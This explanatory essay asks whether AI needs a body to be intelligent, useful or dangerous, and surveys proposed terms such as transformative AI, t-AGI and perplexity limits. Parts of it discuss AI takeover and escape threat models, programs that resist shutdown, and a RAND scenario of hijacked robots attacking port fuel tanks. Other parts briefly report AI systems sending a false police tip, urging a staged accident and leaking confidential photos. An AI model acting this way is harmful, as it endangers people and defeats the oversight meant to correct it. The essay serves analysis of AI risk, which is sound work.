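An advocate of embodiment can reply that language models only seem to manage without a body, because they learn from people who have one. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. They write that any explanation eventually depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. A model that answers correctly is relying on those people's physical experience.

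This is true, but it changes the claim from "an AI needs a body to learn" to "somebody needed a body for the AI to learn from". A company could accept the second claim and never build a robot. People also rely on other people's bodily experience; for example, most people who know that death cap mushrooms are deadly have never eaten one.

A more careful version of the reply is that people who read about mushrooms know from experience what eating and being ill are like, and a language model doesn't. Ma and Narayanan describe a continuing dispute over whether text alone can give words their meaning, and leave it unresolved because their argument doesn't depend on it. If lacking this experience makes a model less intelligent, the model should perform worse at something. The experience evidently wasn't needed for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but lacking it may well make a model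 worse at judging how firm a dough is.

The claim about learning can also become immune to evidence. If everything a model achieves counts as borrowed from human bodies, no model trained on human writing can be a counterexample. A fair test would need a system that learned without any human records. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against themselves, but they learned only Go. Nobody has yet shown that general intelligence could develop with no body anywhere in its history, so "AGI needs a body" could still be true in that sense.

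Spiegel's version in The Gradient is easier to test. Humans have spent hundreds of thousands of years refining their concepts, and models train only on the results, so Spiegel expects models to copy our concepts without learning to form new ones. The 2026 proofs make this prediction less plausible but don't refute it, because a proof can solve an old problem by combining ideas that mathematicians already had. Stronger evidence against it would be mathematicians using new concepts from AI proofs on other problems.

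### Whether it takes a robot to convince people

Tan and Jaiswal point out that there is no accepted test for AGI, so a system will probably count as AGI only when enough influential people think it is. Superhuman chess and high exam scores didn't persuade them, though passing written tests of common sense would persuade some. Tan and Jaiswal predict that most "discerning AI researchers" won't be fully convinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions.

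This claim is about researchers, and it could be true even if an AI without a body had been generally intelligent for years. A survey could test it, as long as people who were already convinced weren't dismissed as undiscerning and left out. The evidence so far is thin. Mathematics, not robotics, did much to change Dwarkesh Patel's mind, but he is a podcaster, not a researcher, and was talking about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought they would probably agree one day that AGI exists, but the definition they used didn't include physical work.

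Whether robots should be the test is a separate question. There is good reason to take a robot's success seriously, because the real world is harder to prepare for than an exam and calls on many abilities at once. Failure is less informative, because if a robot drops a cup, an observer can't easily tell whether the AI planned badly or the hand worked badly.

### The economic effect of an AI without a body

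According to the 2022 argument, AI without a body would also never reach its full economic value, because it couldn't multiply physical output by ten. If AI took over software engineering, the former engineers would still need food, clothes and deliveries.

A simple model shows the force of this. Suppose that everything people make needs physical work and desk work in fixed proportions, and that physical work takes up a share *p* of the time. If AI makes the desk work *s* times faster and leaves the physical work as it was, production speeds up by a factor of

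1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

If physical work takes a fraction *p* of production time and does not speed up, production can go at most 1/*p* times as fast, however much the other work speeds up. For example, if physical work takes 40% of the time, production can go at most 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold increase is possible only if physical work takes no more than 10% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that physical work stays the same. In an online comment, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, wrote that he didn't expect human-level AGI to do human-level physical labor with existing robots, and assumed it would need cheap human-like bodies. But he thought it mattered more that AI could automate research and development, which would radically shorten the wait for more powerful systems. If that research produced better and cheaper robots,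 the limit in the model would rise. How fast it rose would depend on how long the physical work of building factories and mining materials takes.

The Remote Labor Index can't settle this because it excludes physical labor. It would be more relevant to compare output per worker in construction or farming between firms that rely heavily on AI for planning and design and firms that don't.

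## The dispute over whether AI risk is about robots

Whether AI needs a body to be useful is a separate question from whether it needs one to be dangerous. Some people think using robots as the standard example of AI has misled readers about where the danger comes from. Others think researchers have neglected robots by focusing so much on chatbots.

### A complaint about the usual example

In *A rant against robots*, a LessWrong post from about 2019, Lê Nguyên Hoang objected to using robots as examples of AI. Hoang wrote that most people think of robots when they hear "AI", and that even leading academics such as Stuart Russell often use robots as examples. Hoang wanted writers to say "algorithms" instead, and to replace "AGI" with a phrase about algorithms that model the world and plan better than people do.

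Hoang's usual example was YouTube's video recommendation algorithm. Hoang expected the most powerful future systems to resemble it, with copies in many data centers and influence gained by controlling information. Hoang thought an algorithm that could get a 3D printer to make killer drones by sending messages over the internet would be far more dangerous than any of the drones.

Hoang gave three reasons why robots are a misleading example. People can usually unplug a robot, but a program spread over many computers may keep running when some of them fail or misbehave. Hoang wrote "Try to unplug Bitcoin" and doubted that even Google's chief executive could interrupt the company's search engine. People can also watch what a robot does and correct it, whereas YouTube makes millions of recommendations a minute, too many for anyone to check. Finally, capable robots still seemed like science fiction,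 while recommendation algorithms were already shaping what people believed about vaccines.

One reader wrote that they had pictured an uncontrollable AI as a machine in a box that someone could unplug, until the line about Bitcoin changed their mind. Another replied that it is easier to write a program for a single computer, and that systems like the Go program AlphaGo run on a machine with an off switch. This reader thought an AI might later spread over the internet but would start in a box. A third pointed out that the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional ran on several computers, and that only later, stronger versions could run on one. AlphaGo is therefore an awkward example for both sides, because it needed fewer computers as it grew stronger.

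Another commenter objected that AI researchers have good reasons to link AI with robots. The commenter suggested that people may develop much of their way of learning, and even some moral instincts, as babies learning to control their bodies. They didn't think intelligence strictly needs a body, but thought that without one, developers would have to build in much that a robot could learn. Hoang answered that a body has little to do with modeling the world or planning. This exchange was about whether AGI needs a body, and neither answer would show that a recommendation algorithm is harmless.

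### The same reasons applied to a fleet of robots

Hoang compares a single robot with a program that runs in many places, so the two differ in whether they have a body and whether they are distributed. The table separates these differences by adding a program confined to one computer and two kinds of robot fleet.

| System | Body? | Hard to switch off? | Too much activity for people to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
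| Program confined to one computer | No | No | Possibly |
| Recommendation program in many data centers | No | For outsiders, yes | Yes |
| One robot with its own computer | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Fleet run by one model in the cloud | Yes | Depends on who controls the cloud | Yes |
| Fleet in which each robot has its own computer | Yes | Yes, if remote shutdown fails | Yes |

How hard a system is to switch off depends mainly on how many places it runs in and who controls them. The program on one computer has no body, but anyone who can reach the plug can stop it. A company that runs its whole robot fleet from one data center can cut off every robot at once, though it still has to make sure that they stop safely. Google's search engine, one of Hoang's two examples, can keep running when some machines fail, but Google could still shut all of them down. Bitcoin, the other example,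 has no single owner who could do that.

Scale doesn't depend on a body either. If 100,000 robots each made one decision a second, they would make six million a minute, too many for any team of people to review. A body does limit speed somewhat, because an arm carrying a crate has to move slowly enough not to drop it, and a bystander can see it coming. A program that trades shares has no such limit, even on a single computer.

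The point about influence was true in 2019, but it did not describe a permanent difference between robots and programs. Self-driving cars, which Hoang said nobody had yet commercialized, now carry paying passengers. Hoang was right that a dangerous AI need not look like a robot, but "algorithms, not robots" is a poor way to put it because robots run algorithms too. Most of Hoang's worries arise because a system has many copies and acts faster than people can check.

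### Rao's skepticism and a reply to it

Some skeptics cite AI's lack of a body as a reason not to worry. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao accepts that drones may kill more efficiently than guns and that a bad software update could disable a whole fleet of Teslas and cause pile-ups, but calls these normal engineering risks. Rao rejects fears of an AI with superhuman versions of human traits, such as general intelligence or intention, which Rao thinks people have never defined well enough to extrapolate.

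Rao argues that such a fear makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, a phrase philosophers use for having experiences. A robot might meet this condition if it were situated and embodied. Rao calls an AI situated if it has a position in space and time and a boundary between itself and everything else, and embodied if it is made of matter that it cares about and perhaps tries to protect. This definition of embodiment is much stricter than the usual engineering one. The humanoid that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen under GPT-6.2 Astra's control would probably not qualify, because nothing suggests that it cared about its body.

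Rao describes the internet text that the language model GPT-3 learned from as a junk heap that isn't about the world in the way a baby's visual field is. Rao finds training in a robot body more promising, but considers it about as likely to lead to a distinctive danger as ghosts are to be real.

Rao writes more about experience than about power, but readers on LessWrong took the essay to imply roughly this argument:

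1. An AI can threaten humanity only if it is a powerful agent.
2. An AI can become a powerful agent only by learning through a body or something like one.
3. Language models trained on internet text have not learned that way.
4. Therefore these language models don't threaten humanity.

One LessWrong user replied that step 2, even if true, changes almost nothing, because if training in a robot body is the only way to get a powerful agent, people can do that and eventually will. The number of robots wouldn't limit such an AI for long, because it could presumably copy itself into simulated bodies and would then need only more computers.

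This reply is an objection to the conclusion that AI will *never* threaten humanity, which also assumes that nobody will ever build a powerful agent with a body. Many companies are trying to build one. The reply doesn't refute step 4, since language models could still be harmless even if their successors in robots weren't. It also doesn't establish how much time people have. If step 2 is true, the danger is probably further off and would be easier to see coming, because factories full of robots are hard to hide.

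Step 2 looks weaker than it did when Rao wrote. Language models now do long pieces of work as agents, and one sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It had no body and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences. This suggests that pursuing a task in the world requires neither, though it doesn't make these models powerful enough to threaten humanity.

The reply also asked whether Rao thought that nobody would build an AI with a body, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. In a comment under the essay, Rao wrote that even an AI with a body would pose a normal risk, closer to that of sharks or the virus that causes COVID-19. Rao argued that a hundred times more computing power wouldn't make an agent a hundred times more effective, and that people may already be close to the point where more thinking stops helping. Here Rao and the critics really do disagree,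 but about how far intelligence can take an agent rather than about robots. Rao's argument would count equally against fears of an AI without a body.

Their use of "normal" is harder to sort out. Another commenter described an AI that copies itself onto rented servers and encrypts the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao replied that engineers could deal with this as they learned to deal with reactor meltdowns. The commenter objected that people can investigate and change their designs after a meltdown, but might not be able to after losing nearly all their computers. They would still disagree about this if they dropped the words "normal" and "special", because whether people could recover and try again is a question of fact.

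### Sandboxes, trial runs and undoing mistakes

By 2026 some researchers were making the opposite complaint to Hoang's. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, argues that work on aligning AI with human values has focused almost entirely on chatbots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), counts over $18.7 billion raised by companies building general-purpose AI for robots and almost no dedicated funding for making it safe. Both complaints could be true, because Hoang was writing about what most people picture when they hear "AI" and these groups were writing about what safety researchers study.

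PAISI argues that an AI without a body usually has to persuade a person before it can cause physical harm. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami's airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He waited for the truck, gave up and went home. PAISI says a robot would not have given the AI this difficulty. But it acknowledges that today's AI could recruit people more easily than it could do such things with a robot, and that the behavior in the lawsuit arose from a long conversation with one person. The case is an example of a human helper failing, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

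The technical argument is about the methods developers use to contain software. They can run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes do no harm. They can also try an action on a copy of the system first, require approval before it goes ahead, or restore an earlier version. A 2026 post on open questions in physical AI safety argues that these methods become approximate when the AI controls a machine. A simulator never matches a real kitchen exactly, and a log records what the robot's sensors detected, which may not be what happened. A falling load can't be paused while someone decides whether to approve the next action. Even stopping may be dangerous, because a drone that halts its motors in flight will fall.

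Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who announced a physical AI safety lab called Convergent Robotics in a 2026 post, add that shutting down a fleet of robots might require people to go to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Hoang had said roughly the reverse, that programs are harder to switch off than robots. They don't necessarily disagree about any particular system, because Hoang was comparing one robot with a worldwide program, while Alt and colleagues compare a fleet with a model that a company can withdraw from its own servers.

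The contrast between physical and digital actions is also less sharp than the argument requires. Developers can undo a program's changes to a copy of a database, but not an email that a stranger has read or a payment that the recipient has spent, and a test copy of a website doesn't include the people who use the real one. A robot arm sorting plastic blocks inside a locked cage, however, can make many mistakes that someone can fix in a minute. The case for treating robots differently is strongest where an action is hard to reverse and has to happen before a person could review it. Robots take such actions more often than office software does, but a trading program can take them too.

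Alt and colleagues define physical AI as AI that acts directly on the physical world, with at least one actuator and some autonomy. They exclude AI that acts through people. The definition includes drones, self-driving cars and probably many robot vacuum cleaners. Some of these machines are easy to stop, since an owner can simply pick up a vacuum that malfunctions. Alt and colleagues account for such differences by saying that the risk depends on how sophisticated the AI is, how freely the machine can move, and how far it can act as an agent. Hoang used the example of an algorithm that prints killer drones to argue that people should stop talking about robots, but if the algorithm operates the printer itself, it might count as physical AI and so support worrying about physical AI under this definition.

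PAISI covers a narrower subject, which it calls robot foundation models. These are large, general models that take an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and produce the movements to carry it out. Part of its argument depends on these models being different from language models, so that safety methods for one may fail on the other. PAISI wrote that developers don't use language models to control robots directly because language models do it badly. That claim is now out of date, since results from November 2026 show general-purpose language models controlling robots fairly well on some tasks.

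If the same model writes emails and moves robots, more of the existing safety research might apply to robots, but one experiment PAISI describes suggests that some of it won't. While steering a robot, Anthropic's Claude photographed confidential material and gave the pictures to a user who asked for them, though PAISI says the model would refuse to reveal a user's secrets in text. The robot's controller was a language model, so this concern doesn't depend on how "robot foundation model" is defined.

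### Robots that are a software update away

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that when much more capable AI arrives, millions of robots that people already own may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A hostile government or an AI that had escaped human control could take over many robots at once by exploiting a flaw they share or by controlling the channel that sends their updates.

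In one of the paper's scenarios, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack could disrupt a third of the country's container shipping.

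Vermeer and colleagues use the word "robot" for different machines in different parts of their paper. They count self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots to reach a total in the millions. Their worst case requires robots that can move around easily, handle objects skillfully, and carry enough computing power to run AGI. Hardly any of the machines they count meet all three conditions, and they note that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The table applies these two senses, along with the definitions from the physical AI posts, to four systems.

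| Term | Robot vacuum | Self-driving car | General-purpose humanoid | Chatbot that persuades a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot foundation model | No | Usually not | Yes, in its software | No |
| "Robot" in the count of millions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Robot" in the worst case | No | No | Only with enough onboard computing | No |

The warning about millions of robots is therefore too strong if "robot" means a machine that could do almost any physical task, because a software update can't give a vacuum cleaner hands. A weaker warning still holds, because cars and drones can do serious damage with their current abilities. Most of the attack on the ports needs vehicles rather than humanoids, though somebody would have to load the explosives. It doesn't need AGI either, since a well-organized group of human hackers might manage parts of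 it. Vermeer and colleagues say that existing security practices for software-controlled machines could reduce the risks in most settings if people apply them properly.

The requirement for onboard computing may also be too strict. A large model in a data center could steer a robot that has only a modest computer over a network, so an attacker might only need to capture the connection. Defenders could stop such an attack by cutting the connection, but not if the robots carried the whole model onboard.

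Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots receive updates only at authorized wired charging stations, and blocking wireless signals except from approved controllers. They also want robots to have a wireless shutdown mode that first keeps them away from people, then from critical infrastructure. These rules would make sense for a driverless truck as well as a humanoid, so they don't depend on how the paper defines "robot". However, a permanent connection that lets the owner stop a fleet gives an attacker something to break into, a problem Alt and colleagues also raise.

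The paper also suggests banning AGI in robot controllers, but what the ban would cover depends entirely on how AGI is defined. The paper describes AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Under that definition, a manufacturer could comply by using a model that is very good at planning attacks but fails at an unrelated task, such as writing sonnets.

### Whether a takeover would need robots

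Bodies may matter most in the extreme scenario where AI permanently takes control from people. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that a lasting takeover requires AI to be self-sufficient. Data centers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips. People now do most of the physical work of providing these, so an AI that disabled those people would undermine its own survival.

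This argument requires only that the AI can direct machines capable of doing the maintenance. The AI doesn't need a body of its own, or to have learned through one. Hoang's distributed algorithm would need such machines as much as a humanoid would. The argument applies only to an AI that keeps running long term. A program could cause a catastrophe and then stop working because nobody was left to repair its servers, and the note itself says that robots far short of an army might cause a catastrophe by attacking world leaders or running biological laboratories.

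People who accept all this can still disagree about what to work on first, because that depends on which technology arrives sooner. PAISI expects that robots with reliable hands could arrive before disembodied AI can do robotics research by itself, in which case people would have to make those robots safe without that AI's help. If the AI comes first, its safety matters more at the start, because it would be designing the robots.

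## Proposals for clearer terms in writing on AI risk

Hoang wanted people who write about AI risk to say "algorithms" instead of "robots". Other writers have tried to replace "AGI" and similar words with terms that more directly describe what matters about an AI system. Some classify AI by its effects, some by the properties that would make it dangerous, and some by a measured score. Others give a system several ratings and no overall label.

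### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as future AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to make AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, so a definition based on impact suited it.

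Karnofsky also gave a more specific definition, which *Some background on Open Philanthropy's views*, a copy of the same post, describes as "still far from precise". AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

1. It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
2. It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages.
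3. It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

None of these conditions mentions a body, but the second involves physical work, because a large share of the world's jobs are in farming, building and transport. An AI that could do every desk job and nothing else might qualify by wages but not by number of jobs. OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify which measure "most" refers to, whereas Karnofsky names both and accepts either.

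People soon used the term "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some writers meant changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note clarifying that it meant the drastic kind, not what people usually call a "fourth industrial revolution".

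In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three grades of AI to keep these senses apart. Narrowly transformative AI changes one part of society in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI does this across most of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They prefer these terms to "AGI" partly because AI could transform society without human-level cognition. Presumably, AI could also transform society without having a body.

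The main problem with a definition by effect is that nobody can apply it with confidence until the effect has happened. An engineer in 1780 could have measured how much coal a steam engine burned, but could not have known whether the engine would transform the world. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release next month is in the same position. The effect also depends on things outside the model, such as whether hospitals are allowed to use it, so the same model might be transformative in one future and not in another.

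Karnofsky could reply that the term "transformative AI" was meant for choosing priorities, which requires only a probability. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and anyone could dispute that figure in 2016 without waiting for the outcome. The second condition is also about what AI can do, so researchers could test it in advance. That makes it much more useful to a regulator than the other two, but less purely a definition by effect.

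### Carlsmith's dangerous properties

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the danger that AI systems will take power away from people, and describes the kind of system that could do it. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that give a lot of power to whoever does them well, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It must use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It must also have "strategic awareness", meaning that these models represent fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

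A chess program meets none of the three conditions. It beats every human, but at a task that confers no power, and it plans only moves on the board. A model that designs proteins might meet the first condition, since biological research can confer power, but it would fail the other two if it only returned designs on request.

The definition does not depend on whether a system has a body. A system that plans better than any general qualifies whether it runs in a tank or a data center, and a robot doesn't qualify just because it can lift a car. This makes the definition more useful than "AGI" for writing about risk, because it separates whether a system might try to take power from whether it would need machines to keep that power.

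Carlsmith's definition excludes some dangerous systems. A terrorist could misuse the protein model, and the explosive-laden drones in RAND's hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach need no strategic awareness. Carlsmith was defining the subject of a single argument, which is not about misuse by people, so these exclusions become a serious fault only when someone uses his definition to decide which AI needs regulating at all.

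Strategic awareness is also hard to detect, because it concerns the knowledge a system uses when it plans. Any good language model can write a sensible essay on why a person with a long project would want to control its budget, but it might never use that knowledge in its own planning. Researchers could give an agent a long task, leave permissions within its reach that the task doesn't require, and see whether it takes them and what it does with them. The result would be ambiguous if the agent recognized the test. Still, researchers can run such a test before any harm happens, which isn't possible for most definitions by effect.

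### Ngo's t-AGI

Some writers want a measurable threshold for AGI. In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* to do the task. A one-second AGI has to do things like recognizing objects at a glance. A one-hour AGI has to write short articles and do well in exams, and a one-month AGI has to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries.

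Ngo's proposal replaces a yes-or-no question with a number. Two people who argue over whether a model is AGI can instead ask whether it is a one-day AGI, and if they still disagree, they know which experts to hire to test it. The proposal doesn't require a body, because Ngo considers only cognitive tasks. This limit is useful because the time a person needs for a physical task is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Putting a plate in a dishwasher rack takes a person a few seconds, but the models that controlled a simulated humanoid almost never managed it.

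How long a cognitive task takes a person is not a very reliable guide to whether an AI can do it either. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but in the same fall the best agent failed more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, most of which take a freelancer a day or two. An AI can therefore be far beyond a one-month AGI in mathematics but short of a one-day AGI in video production, and a single value of *t* for "most" tasks hides the difference. Ngo's idea still works if people report *t* separately for each field.

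The cost of testing is a harder problem. To check that a system is a one-month AGI, someone has to pay many experts in many fields to work for a month each, and by then the developer may have released a better model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has had a related difficulty. In November 2026, its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

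### Limiting AI by perplexity

Perplexity is much cheaper to measure, because it needs no human experts. It indicates how well a language model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The model reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone shows the model "I really like" and notes the probability it gave to "chocolate". They do this for each token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If the model gave the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average is

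L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and the perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both. Suppose a test has two tokens, and the model gave one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.2. Then L = (0.69 + 1.61)/2 = 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 3.2 equally likely tokens.

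Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should all track this figure and use it in shared safety standards. With the essay, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own values of L, measured on computer code kept out of training. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, so the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

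Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in a broader proposal. They want companies to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

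The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, while a log-perplexity of 0.8 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a person at anything. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. To use the scores to limit how far AI may exceed people, someone would still have to test what models at each score can do.

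Perplexity also doesn't depend on whether a model controls a body. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same score whether it is tidying a kitchen through a humanoid or answering email, so a limit would restrict both uses equally. The limit would also cover a robot model that a company builds by further training a general model, because it would cover the general model. But systems that don't predict text have no such score, including a small controller that learned to walk in a simulator and a self-driving system that learned only from driving. A limit on perplexity could therefore replace the word "superintelligence" in an agreement between AI companies, but not the word "robot" in a safety law.

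### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised Pachocki for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

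| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that the measure tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, not the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

Kaplan also thinks that a company could get around the limit with almost no downside. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that changes to training could make the score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens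 that appear in the text. Anyone would notice that trick, but an auditor might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks helped cause some recent incidents. If so, a limit meant to make AI safer could make each model somewhat more dangerous for its level of ability.

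Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some independent evidence on how much a cap would slow progress. It estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast over time as the best models overall. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure carries over to the leading companies' private models, or to a world in which a cap left companies only other ways to improve their models. Companies would presumably put more effort into those other ways, so halving may be optimistic.

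Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favor the limit. They think its omissions make it incomplete rather than harmful, and that companies could improve a standard once they had accepted it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

Kaplan's evidence is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he also named the gap after pretraining as one of four problems with the idea. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree less than a summary like "OpenAI wants a perplexity limit and Anthropic objects" suggests. Kaplan wants to track the ability of finished models, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up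 AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to how much of the work on new models AI does. The remaining disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan is mostly about how much weight each measurement should get.

### Profiles instead of a label

Writers can report several numbers if one leaves out too much. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate AI agents on autonomy (how far an agent can act without people directing it), efficacy (how much it can perceive and change its environment), goal complexity (how involved its goals can be), and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). These ratings can describe a system without anyone having to decide whether it is "really" an agent. A thermostat, for example, gets very low ratings for most of these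 properties.

Having a body is covered under efficacy, which depends on how much control an agent has and what kind of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, such as a game, its actions have no direct effect on anything outside. In a mediated environment, it affects the physical world indirectly, through people or other systems. In a physical environment, it acts on things directly. For the same degree of control, an agent's efficacy is lowest in a simulated environment, higher in a mediated one and highest in a physical one.

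The table shows how three systems rate on the scales. The ratings are rough, and someone who knows a particular product well might change some of them.

| | Coding agent | Robot vacuum | Humanoid driven by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Medium: works alone for hours on a task that a person sets | Medium: cleans on a schedule for weeks, but makes few choices | Medium: plans a chore from one instruction, usually with people watching |
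| Environment | Mediated | Physical | Physical |
| Control over it | Potentially large: files, accounts, messages | Slight | Moderate: can move many objects, but often fails |
| Goal complexity | High: breaks a project into many steps | Low | Medium: chores with several steps |
| Generality | Fairly broad | One task | Several kinds of chore |

These profiles distinguish a coding agent from a model driving a simulated humanoid, which were classified the same way under five earlier definitions of a robot, an agent and an embodied system. The coding agent acts in a mediated environment and the simulated humanoid in a simulated one. If the same model moves from the simulated G1 to a real one, its environment changes from simulated to physical, while its autonomy and generality may stay the same. Describing the move this way helps specify what the Artificial Analysis test did not show.

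A system's environment depends on how people use it, not on its weights, so one model can have many profiles. A coding agent that works on a sealed copy of a database is in a simulated environment until somebody connects it to the real one. The boundaries between types of environment can be unclear. The model that sent the false tip was in a mediated environment, since the tip could affect the world only if a person or another system acted on it. An agent that turns off a pump through a utility's control software also works through another system, but no person has to act for the water to stop.

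The weakest part of the scheme is that it combines control and environment in one efficacy rating. The vacuum has slight control over a physical environment, while a coding agent with access to a bank's payment system has a great deal of control over a mediated one. Ranking them requires deciding how much extra weight to give a body, which is what people disagree about in the debate over robots and risk. Reporting control and environment separately, as the table does, avoids this problem.

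A profile doesn't give the yes-or-no answer that a law needs, but a law can set a threshold on it, for example by requiring a license for agents with high autonomy in physical environments. The regulator still has to defend that threshold, but this is easier than defending a definition of "robots", because critics can say which rating should change. Such a law would still single out a kind of system, whereas Casey and Lemley would rather have it name the harmful conduct.

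### Whether people disagree because they value different things

Clearer terms may help less than these proposals assume. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that people define AGI differently because they have different values, so better wording won't bring them to agree.

They begin by calling "intelligence" a thick concept, meaning that, like "health", it both describes and evaluates. To call behavior intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who designs a test of intelligence has to decide which abilities deserve approval. They also think people should decide which technologies are worth building based on what they value. Defining AGI involves both choices, because companies use AGI as a goal.

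One of their examples is whether AGI includes physical tasks. They write that "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice", and that it can influence which systems people build. A care worker who thinks that lifting a frightened patient out of bed takes as much intelligence as writing a legal brief will want the test for AGI to include lifting, while a software company may not. They could agree on exactly what every existing machine can do and still disagree about the test. A sharper definition wouldn't settle this, because one of them would reject it.

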